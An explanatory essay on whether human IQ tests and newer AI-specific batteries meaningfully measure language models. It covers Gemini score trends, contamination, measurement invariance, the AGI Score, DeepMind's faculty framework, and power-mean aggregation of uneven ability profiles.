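The pattern and algebra questions have five options, so a model that guesses will get about 20% right. Gemini 1.5 Flash did little better than that on patterns and on algebra in pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 algebra problems in each form. Part of the improvement across the table may come from model size, since the Flash models are smaller than the Pro models. But the improvement between Pro models is also large, with the score on algebra in pictures rising from 28% for 1.5 Pro to 97% for 3.1 Pro.

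### Whether visual ability stood still

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that AI models improved far more quickly at algebra problems presented in words than at those presented in pictures. They also conclude that visual-perceptual organisation, which they test by asking models to identify missing parts, remained "largely stagnant". Their figures support the conclusion about algebra only for the middle of the period. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of the problems in words and 69% in pictures, but the difference was about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Flash and had disappeared by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

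The claim of stagnation fits the first three models, which found between 53% and 55% of the missing parts. The next three found 63%, 69% and 80%. With only 49 questions, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 to 15 percentage points, so any single increase could be chance, but the steady rise of 27 points from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro is unlikely to be. This ability did improve, but later and less than the others. The visual scores of OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4, showed similar trends.

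The researchers also suggest that the gap between language and vision reflects a basic limit in how the models are built, which more data and computing power may not overcome. In 2024 they had already suggested that models might need separate, specialised designs for vision. The later Gemini results count against a fixed limit, at least for the tasks in this benchmark. But they don't show that more data and computing power were enough, because Google has not published what it changed between versions.

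The researchers' overall measure of progress has the same weakness as the average of Wechsler indexes. They estimated that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about 52 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for 1.5 Flash. If the older model had an even chance of answering a question correctly, the newer one would be right 98% of the time. But this estimate assumes that the odds rise by the same factor on every subtest.

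In the raw results, the improvement from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro differed greatly between tasks. On algebra in pictures, 1.5 Flash got 12 answers right and 27 wrong, while 3.1 Pro got 38 right and 1 wrong, so the odds of a right answer rose about 85-fold. On missing parts, the results went from 26 right and 23 wrong to 39 right and 10 wrong, so the odds rose only about 3.5-fold.

The benchmark has other limits. Its scores compare models with one another, not with people, so they don't show whether finding 80% of the missing parts is good by human standards. Vocabulary makes up 184 of the 428 questions but hardly separates the models, which did about as well on rare words as on common ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored at least 97% on seven of the nine subtests, and the researchers accept that the current questions are unlikely to detect further progress.

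### Newer models and other tests

The newest model with Wechsler scores in either paper is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. For recent models, the closest results come from Tracking AI, a website that gives models IQ-style questions. One of its two sets of questions is unpublished, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. According to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from July, GPT-5.6 scored 136 on that set and Claude Fable 5 scored 130. As the report notes, these scores mainly reflect abstract reasoning, pattern recognition and logic, so they are more like a high score on Matrix Reasoning than a high Full Scale IQ.

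A study of 18 older models suggests that the size of the gap between language and vision depends heavily on the test. Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues used a self-scoring IQ test from 1996, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, a gap of 22 points that is no larger than the one in Pearson's sample report. But the visual score is an average, and every model got every question wrong on the task of counting particular shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

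Haznitrama and colleagues tested another ability with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test in which a person must work out the rule for sorting cards when told only whether each choice was right. The examiner then changes the rule without warning. On the easy version, presented as text, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time and worked out six rules in succession. Even a perfect player would make some mistakes, because the only sign of a new rule is that the old one stops working.

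*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compared six Google and OpenAI models on eight abilities. Their overall levels differed, but their profiles had much the same shape. The newer Gemini models were ahead mainly in planning and in controlling their own thinking. General knowledge was the strongest ability for five of the six models, which resembles the Wechsler results, where even Gemini Nano got the top score for general knowledge.

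Some visual tasks that people find easy remain very hard for recent models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems, many of which require searching a whole picture systematically, for example to count the regions it is divided into. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96%, and none scored below 94%.

Claude Fable 5's three correct answers are hard to reconcile with an IQ of 130 unless the two tests require different abilities. A pattern puzzle usually contains a few clear shapes, and the hard part is finding the rule. To count regions, the solver has to keep track of which parts of the picture it has already covered, but doesn't need to find a clever rule.

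*HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, divides visual perception more finely. In an early round of testing, every model failed on 62% of the counting questions. The best scores were 45% for reading text in images and 50% for visual reasoning. No model was best at everything, and models with similar totals could have quite different strengths.

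## Whether a human test score means the same thing for a machine

A psychologist who learns that someone has an IQ of 136 can expect that person to learn quickly and do well on many tests they have never taken. GPT-5.6 got the same score on IQ-style questions, but these expectations come from research on people and may not hold for a machine.

### What an IQ test takes for granted

Few people have to arrange coloured blocks in daily life, but people who do well at Block Design tend to do well at other spatial tasks, so an examiner can learn about a wide ability from a small sample of it. This works partly because people have similar eyes and memories, have handled objects since infancy, and usually fail a task for one of a few familiar reasons. It also works because they have not practised the questions, since the score of someone who had studied the answer key would predict very little.

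The flanker task, a classic test of attention, shows how much a test can assume. People see a row of letters such as BBCBB and press one key if the middle letter is X or C, and another if it is B or V. The outer letters can distract people into pressing the wrong key, but they are still right about 93% to 96% of the time. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave a written version of the task to six fairly small open-weight models. On rows like BBCBB, the models were right only about 40% to 60% of the time, roughly the same as guessing.

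In a person, such a result would suggest serious trouble ignoring distractions. The models may have had the same trouble, or, as de Langis and colleagues point out, they may have been unable to tell which letter was in the centre. The task's designers never had to rule that out, because any adult who can read the letters can find the middle one.

### A 960-line program with an ordinary IQ

In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) showed how badly the usual inference can fail. Their program, a student project at Monash University in Australia, had about 960 lines of code. It looked for key words to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For example, in the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, each number from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. For word puzzles, the program searched a list of 25,143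 words. Asked for two letters that complete "wi" and begin a word ending in "nt", it could find "de", which gives "wide" and "dent".

The program averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but about 60 on two others that relied more on language and general knowledge. The researchers helped it by rewriting most of the questions in a format it could read and by giving it the marks expected from guessing on questions it couldn't attempt, including all those with pictures. The program couldn't answer a familiar question put in unfamiliar words, which nobody would expect of a person who scored 107.

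In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011) proposed his IQ battery for computers and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that the 2003 program had already done so, at least in part. *AI Evaluation* (2014) concedes that the program reached only the easier level of the challenge, in which programmers may prepare for the types of question.

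Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with Detterman that IQ tests are better measures than chess or the Turing test, but they objected that a century of refinement had specialised these tests for people. In people, skill at completing series is closely related to the general factor, but the program was good at completing series and had very little general ability. Psychologists could respond by choosing only questions that current machines fail, and choosing again whenever machines improve. Such a battery would separate people from machines without measuring the intelligence of either, as a CAPTCHA does with the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

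Machines have since become much less specialised. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests, starting in the 1960s, and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. It warned against the "big switch" approach, in which a program identifies the type of problem and passes it to a routine written for that type. Current language models answer questions about vocabulary, arithmetic and number series in ordinary wording, although nobody wrote a separate routine for each. This makes the 2003 example much less persuasive. But a model's training data can also prepare it for a test, and this is harder to detect than a routine in a short program.

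### Questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data included the test questions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that applies psychological testing to language models, explains that the model may then reproduce memorised patterns instead of showing what it can do. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a test unaided, but its training data contained 30% of the questions with their answers. If it remembers all of those answers and solves 60% of the remaining questions, it will score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%. Someone comparing it with an earlier model could easily mistake the extra 12 points for an improvement in reasoning.

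The companies behind the ten models that took the WAIS-IV keep their training data secret, as *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* acknowledges, so outsiders can't check whether it included any of Wechsler's questions. This matters less for Vocabulary, because people also learn the meaning of words from text, and the subtest is supposed to detect that learning. A remembered answer to a Matrix Reasoning problem is much more misleading, because that subtest is supposed to show how someone deals with a problem they have not seen.

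Close copies of test items are harder to judge. A model that has trained on thousands of pattern puzzles may have learned to solve them, which is a real skill, but the human norms describe people who have seen very few. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) mention the remedy of giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. That would make the models more comparable with one another but even less comparable with the people in the norm sample.

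### When reading replaces remembering

A test score can also mean something different for a machine without contamination. All ten models in the Wechsler study repeated nine digits in order, which only 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 can do, but the models didn't have to remember the digits, which were still in the prompt.

In later experiments, language models recalled much longer strings of digits than people did. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) showed digits one at a time to 50 people, who could recall an average of 6.88. The nine models in the study made no mistakes with strings of up to 20 digits. The six models that de Langis and colleagues tested were nearly perfect with 50 digits.

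Wang and colleagues then had each model read the material, save notes under at most four headings, and answer from the notes alone. The models' results became much more like people's. On a scale where 1 means that the models' scores have the same distribution as people's, one small model gained 0.61 on the digit task. Telling the models to behave like people in an experiment had made no difference on this task. The similarity is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers chose four headings to match a common estimate of human working memory. But the experiment strongly suggests that the models' perfect scores depended on being able to reread the digits.

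Repeating digits backwards requires more than copying. People manage about five digits on average, while the smaller models that de Langis and colleagues tested became less accurate beyond 15 to 20. The task therefore measures something in these models, perhaps how reliably they carry out a long procedure, but a clinician's usual interpretation of the score would still be wrong.

A test's format can also put models at a disadvantage, even when people take it under the same conditions. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, whose rules change, the six models were right 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for people. The researchers did not let the models reason step by step, because people have to answer quickly. GPT-5 later got 84%, but it is a much stronger model and took an easy version, so the ban on reasoning may explain only part of the gap. Still, *Anthropocentric bias in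 language model evaluation* (2024) warns that evaluators can overlook such obstacles and wrongly conclude that a model lacks the ability.

### Failure after a small change

Examiners can treat one question as a sample of many because someone who can work out the price of seven apples can almost certainly work out the price of seven pears. AI models have been less consistent across similar questions. Sühr and colleagues cite research in which reordering the answer options lowered models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and other work in which models did better when the correct answer was a common string of words.

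De Langis and colleagues gave each task in 30 versions, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts, and averaged the results. This is fairer than using a single prompt, which may happen to suit one model. But the average can hide how much a model's performance depends on the prompt. A model that solves every question in half the versions scores 50%, as does a model that solves half the questions in every version. The first has an ability that it can't reliably use, while the second has a limited but stable ability.

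### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met a milder form of this problem when they gave the same test to people with different languages or cultures. They ask whether the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model of one subtest:

score = *α* + *λ* × ability + error

Ability is measured in standard deviations from the human mean. *α* is the average score of test-takers with average ability, and *λ*, the loading, is how many points the score rises with each standard deviation of ability. Because *λ* is in points, it can exceed 1, unlike a loading expressed as a correlation. Under full invariance, *α*, *λ* and the spread of the errors are the same in both groups.

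Suppose that on Digit Span a person with an average memory scores 10 (*α*), and each standard deviation of memory above average adds 2 points (*λ*). A score of 19 would then suggest a memory 4.5 standard deviations above average. If every model scores 19 because it can reread the digits, *α* is 19 for models and *λ* is zero, so the score can't be used to estimate how much a model could retain without the text.

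To test for invariance, researchers would give the same questions to a large group of people and a large group of AI systems. They would estimate *α* and *λ* for each question in each group, then check whether a model that forces these values to be equal across the groups fits the data clearly worse than one that lets them differ. If *λ* matches but *α* doesn't, researchers can compare how strongly abilities are related within each group, but they can't conclude that a machine and a person with the same score are equally able.

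Researchers can also check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues use this method in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* to find where chatbots' strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) identifies five questions on a new 21-question physics test that would justify such a check, because answers from Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 models differed most on them, both from one another's and from those of 267 first-year students. If different questions are hard for models and for students, equal total scores can reflect different knowledge.

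Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality testing. Among 470 people, agreement with a statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise concluded that human personality tests don't carry over to the models of the time.

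This is limited evidence about IQ tests, because personality questions have no right answers and a hundred runs of GPT-4 are not like a hundred people. The runs differ only because the model chooses some words at random, and on 18 of the 60 statements its answers never varied. The result shows that the questionnaire doesn't describe variation between runs of GPT-4 the way it describes variation between people, but not whether an ability test could describe the differences between GPT-4 and other models.

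### What a representative sample of machines would be

Researchers studying different models would first need to decide what counts as one test-taker. GPT-5.2 got the first question of the physics test right 80.0% of the time with its reasoning turned off and 96.7% with medium reasoning, while 87.0% of the students did. Researchers could treat these settings as two test-takers or as one, and that choice determines whether GPT-5.2 beats the students on this question.

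To set norms for machines, researchers would need a population to sample from. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous", because a programmer can build a machine with any pattern of abilities, including one that solves the hardest questions and fails the easiest. That is true of all the machines that could be built, but researchers could define a narrower population, such as the language models that companies currently sell, though its norms would soon be out of date.

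A long list of models may contain few independent ones. Hugging Face's leaderboard had about 4,500, but Sühr and colleagues note that many derive from very few original models. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent cases such a sample is equivalent to by dividing its size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of members in each family of related cases and *ρ* is how strongly scores within a family correlate. If the 4,500 models came from 50 families of 90 and *ρ* were 0.8, they would be equivalent to 4,500 / (1 + 89 × 0.8), or about 62 independent models, compared with the 2,200 people behind the WAIS-IV norms.

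Models also tend to vary less than people do. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses attempts to try out new exam questions on language models instead of people. Nearly all the simulated students answer easy questions correctly, so researchers can't tell which questions are the easiest. Ten models also systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about item response theory, a family of methods that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Evaluators increasingly use it to rank models, although benchmark data often differ from the human data for which psychologists developed it.

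### Adapt human tests, replace them or judge results alone

Ye and colleagues think psychological methods can be useful for AI, provided researchers check them. They use terms such as "personality" only for patterns in a model's output, without claiming that the model has a mind. They also say that studies which only give a model a questionnaire and report the score have limited scientific value, because they don't test reliability and validity. On this view, researchers can start with a human test and then find out which parts of it work.

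Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start with how models differ from one another and design tests to measure those differences. They compare giving a human test to a model with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm. If the monitor showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. They also worry that news of a model passing the bar exam may encourage people to trust it with legal work. A US judge has already sanctioned three lawyers who cited cases that AI had invented.

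The comparison with a robot, which has no pulse, is fair for traits such as anxiety but less convincing for arithmetic, because a model that solves new arithmetic problems in many forms plainly has some ability at arithmetic. Sühr and colleagues accept that some human traits may apply to models, given enough evidence. Their own proposal also faces the problem of what to sample, which they list as unsolved.

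Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude from matching behaviour that a machine works as people do. They discuss Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, not trained on one of the key experiments, could match people's behaviour about as well as Centaur once they had information about how that experiment worked. Their LAPITHS framework therefore also considers how closely a system's structure resembles the human one, and how general the system is.

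This is a strong argument against using Centaur to explain human thought. It is weaker against an IQ score, because someone who wants to know whether a model can solve problems may not care whether it solves them as people do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's method as incompetent merely because it isn't human. The paper recommends studying both behaviour and mechanism, rather than treating performance as all that counts.

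For a particular job, performance may be all that counts. A company that needs long numbers copied correctly has no reason to mind that the model rereads them. Norms can also be used simply to report, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 99.9% of people on a set of verbal questions. The mechanism matters when people use the score to predict something else, because how a system gets its answers affects which other tasks it can do, whether or not Block's lookup machine is intelligent. A person who can remember nine digits will probably cope well with long spoken instructions, but a model that can repeat 50 may still lose track of an instruction once it no longer has access to the text.

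*Defining Intelligence*, an article on the Mensa Foundation's website, offers a compromise by describing what AI has shown so far as "artificial achievement and expertise" rather than intelligence. That description fits Information and Vocabulary scores well, but it fits GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 less well because players have to discover the goal of each game.

### Whether newly generated questions solve the problem

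Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend replacing fixed collections of test questions with programs that generate new ones. This prevents a model from memorising the exact answers, but it doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. In a digit span test, for example, an examiner can make up every string at random, so that no model has seen it before, and the models will still be rereading the digits rather than remembering them.

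Generated questions may also be new only on the surface. A program that makes number series by choosing a starting number and a step, each from 1 to 100, can produce 10,000 different questions. A test-taker who already knows to add the difference between the last two numbers to the last one can answer all of them without working out anything new.

More sophisticated generators have had the same problem. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo helped to design the C-test, which defines the difficulty of a series by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Norms are therefore not needed to determine which questions are hard, and people's scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. But Sanghi and Dowe's program could do slightly better than people on it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also report that simple algorithms beat people on a varied set of randomly generated tasks that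 were new to the algorithms. These examples are old, but they show that a machine with little general ability can outscore people even on a test with new questions and a mathematical definition of difficulty.

New kinds of problem are more informative than new examples of a familiar kind. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest combining existing problems and varying how they are presented, which makes it harder to prepare a routine for each. If a model's score drops sharply when the kind of problem changes, that is evidence that the earlier score described a narrower skill. One drop might only mean that the model had trouble with the new format, so testers would need to try several such changes.

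### How far the same objections reach single tests

The Turing test avoids some of these problems. It needs no norms, since a real person takes part in every game, and the interrogator can follow up a suspicious answer. Sanghi and Dowe thought this was why their program could do well on IQ tests but Turing's game would be much harder for it. A good interrogator has to think, whereas giving an IQ test takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. Contamination means something different in a test of imitation, because learning from human conversations is an obvious way to become good at imitating people. But anyone who concludes from a machine's win that it can also reason well is relying on experience with people, just as a psychologist does when interpreting an IQ.

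Tests that compare only machines don't need to be invariant between machines and people, but they may still need to be invariant between one model and another. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question counts equally, a company can raise its model's total far more by improving it at law than at chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call the result a gain in general intelligence. But they defend using benchmarks to rank models. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new pictures, the programs' scores changed but their order stayed the same. Such rankings are stable only among systems trained on the same data, and people and language models don't learn from the same data.

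*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether the benchmark was valid. Nearly all had a weakness in at least one area, such as how they defined the ability, chose the tasks or interpreted the scores. Kearns describes two checks that would help, both of which require more than one test. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also be distinguishable from scores for other abilities, which is called discriminant validity.

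A misleading score is therefore harder to detect with a single test. Sanghi and Dowe remarked that it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another. Their program's scores ranged almost as widely, from 59 to 112.5, which was a good reason to doubt that it had the general ability the tests were supposed to measure. Someone who had seen only its results on Eysenck's tests would have found nothing unusual.

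## Test batteries built for AI, and how to combine an uneven profile

Tests designed for humans rely on assumptions about the test-taker that may not hold for a machine, so several groups have built new batteries for AI systems, choosing the abilities and tasks themselves. Models' results on these batteries have been about as uneven as their Wechsler scores, so researchers also have to decide whether and how to combine the results.

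### The contests meant to replace the Turing test

In 2014 news outlets reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled a third of its interrogators in short conversations, partly by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with limited English. Early the next year about 50 researchers met in Austin, Texas, to plan better tests. According to Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon*, they agreed unanimously that diverse abilities require diverse tests, and outlined several contests.

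One contest used Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing a word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councillors, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Other contests involved interpreting pictures and videos, answering questions from school exams, and helping a person to assemble furniture. The psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the organisers, suggested that machines might one day compete in a "Turing Decathlon". Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso presented the proposals in *AI Magazine* in 2016. Three IBM researchers proposed a similar competition, the I-athlon, the same year.

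The decathlon never became an established event. The Winograd contest took place once, in 2016, and the best program got 58% of the questions right, where guessing would get about half. By 2019 language models were getting about 90%, and another program had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a school science exam. General-purpose models can now attempt all of the contests except the furniture one, which requires a robot. The organisers had chosen tasks that machines of the time did badly, so the list was little help in deciding what to test once machines improved.

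### CHC theory as a list of abilities

Later designers took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence (also called fluid reasoning) from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills). John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll's 1993 survey of more than 400 sets of test results arranged human abilities in three levels.

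General intelligence is at the top of the hierarchy of abilities. Below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and below those are narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a series. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives totals of nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones. The five main indexes of the WAIS-5 correspond closely to five of the broad abilities.

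The broad abilities correlate, but they develop differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life than crystallised knowledge. This is a good reason to measure the two separately in people, but a weaker one in AI models, which don't age.

Da Pelo and colleagues point out that psychologists keep revising the theory. It also doesn't settle how many abilities a test of AI should cover. Da Pelo and colleagues reduced it to five areas for their framework, while the best-known battery for AI has ten.

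### Ten abilities at 10% each

That battery comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop CHC theory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as AI that can match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of these abilities. Each of the battery's ten abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to a total "AGI Score".

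| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
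| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

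Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a system must be able to do and give examples, but let graders choose the best tests available at the time instead of setting fixed questions. This makes the battery harder to train for than a fixed benchmark, and it won't become obsolete when one dataset does. However, two graders can reach different totals. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which the battery illustrates with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. GPT-5 did well on the easy version of that test that Haznitrama and colleagues later used, so a grader who accepted that version might have given it credit.

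GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of the available points that it earned. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 did better than 57% of people, because the scale has no norms. It also doesn't mean that developers had done 57% of the work. A score of 100% represents mastery of every area tested, which many well-educated adults presumably lack.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 missed 43 points, ten of them for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that a model stops learning when its training ends. It can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but it doesn't retain that information for the next one.

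GPT-5 lost about as many points on tasks involving pictures as it did on memory storage, but the picture losses are spread over several abilities. It lost six points for visual processing, three for visual working memory, and two for inferring rules, which Khoja and Hiscott attribute mainly to poor perception. They report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style matrices when given a description in words instead of the image. A single weakness can therefore lower several of the ten scores and affect the total more than the equal weights suggest.

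In August 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were still the only models with scores on the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition. Newer models would very probably score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves algebra problems as well in pictures as in words, and a later OpenAI model has nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. Earlier in 2026, in *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected that GPT-5.4, with software that let it work as an agent, would beat GPT-5's profile, especially on memory. But Todd doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

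Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would fix nearly all of GPT-5's weaknesses but that memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja was more confident in this forecast after seeing newer models.

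### When a workaround counts as an ability

The zero for memory storage depends on a rule about which aids a system may use. A developer can give a model notes on past conversations or let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept such methods as memory. They call them "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that feeding a model everything it needs to remember is expensive and fails for tasks that take weeks.

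The blog post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the paper applies this idea inconsistently, because GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that let it write out its reasoning before answering. That could also count as using a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.

The objection is fair, because the paper offers no general rule for telling an ability from a workaround, but the distinction is still useful. Someone with amnesia who keeps careful notes may never miss an appointment. A doctor would still want to record the amnesia, because the person is likely to struggle whenever the notes are missing or too long to read. An employer might care only about the appointments. Evaluators could report results both with and without the notes.

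### DeepMind's ten faculties and its profile without a total

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once. Isaac Galatzer-Levy, who led the work on the AIQ Benchmark, is a co-author.

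The two lists overlap only partly. Mathematics, together with reading and writing, makes up a fifth of the AGI Score, but DeepMind's list includes neither as a faculty. DeepMind lists metacognition and social cognition as faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several abilities and leave out movement, which DeepMind includes under generation. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten abilities, but DeepMind measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

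DeepMind's framework also includes norms. Burnell and colleagues want a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education to do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions and tools. A system's result on each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. They also want the tasks to be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent auditor.

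The framework has no overall score. The closest it comes is to sort systems into three groups: those that fall below the human median on at least one faculty, those that exceed it on all ten, and those that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. A system that falls below the median on one faculty stays in the lowest group, however well it does on the others.

Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's scores followed a normal curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in eleven would do so. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. Most people are below the median on at least one faculty, so a system that falls short on one may still be as balanced as most people are. Burnell and colleagues say only that such a system is likely to struggle in at least some real situations, which is also true of most people.

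The framework is a plan rather than a finished battery. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where existing tests have the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until good tests exist for these, any average of existing benchmarks will leave out or inadequately cover half the faculties on DeepMind's list.

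### Averages that punish a weakness

Adding up points, as the AGI Score does, lets a high score on one ability make up for a low score on another. This property is called compensability. Wechsler's total has it too. But a designer can choose a rule that allows less of it, using a family of averages called power means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

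When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the scores' product. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all the scores. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. Its arithmetic mean is 50, its geometric mean is 30 and its harmonic mean is 18. For a system that scores 50 on both, all three means are 50. The choice of mean also affects how much each improvement counts. Adding ten points to either of the unequal scores raises the arithmetic mean to 55. Raising the 90 to 100 increases the geometric mean only to 32, while raising the 10 to 20 increases it to 42.

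The rule for combining scores can change which model comes first. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). The main reason is one benchmark about understanding what is on a computer screen, on which Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead on both means. Anyone using the geometric mean therefore needs to be confident that a very low score reflects an inability and not, for example, a fault in how the test presented its pictures.

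### Fourati's measure and the problem of zero

Fourati argues that the arithmetic mean makes AI models look more general than they are. On this view, a system that can't store memories is not general, however good it is at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to agreeing when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. That comparison fits the lowest score or the harmonic mean better than the sum they calculate.

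Instead of choosing one value of *p*, Fourati averages the power mean over every value from −1 to 1:

score = ½ × ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. These figures use an earlier version of the ability scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58% rather than 57%.

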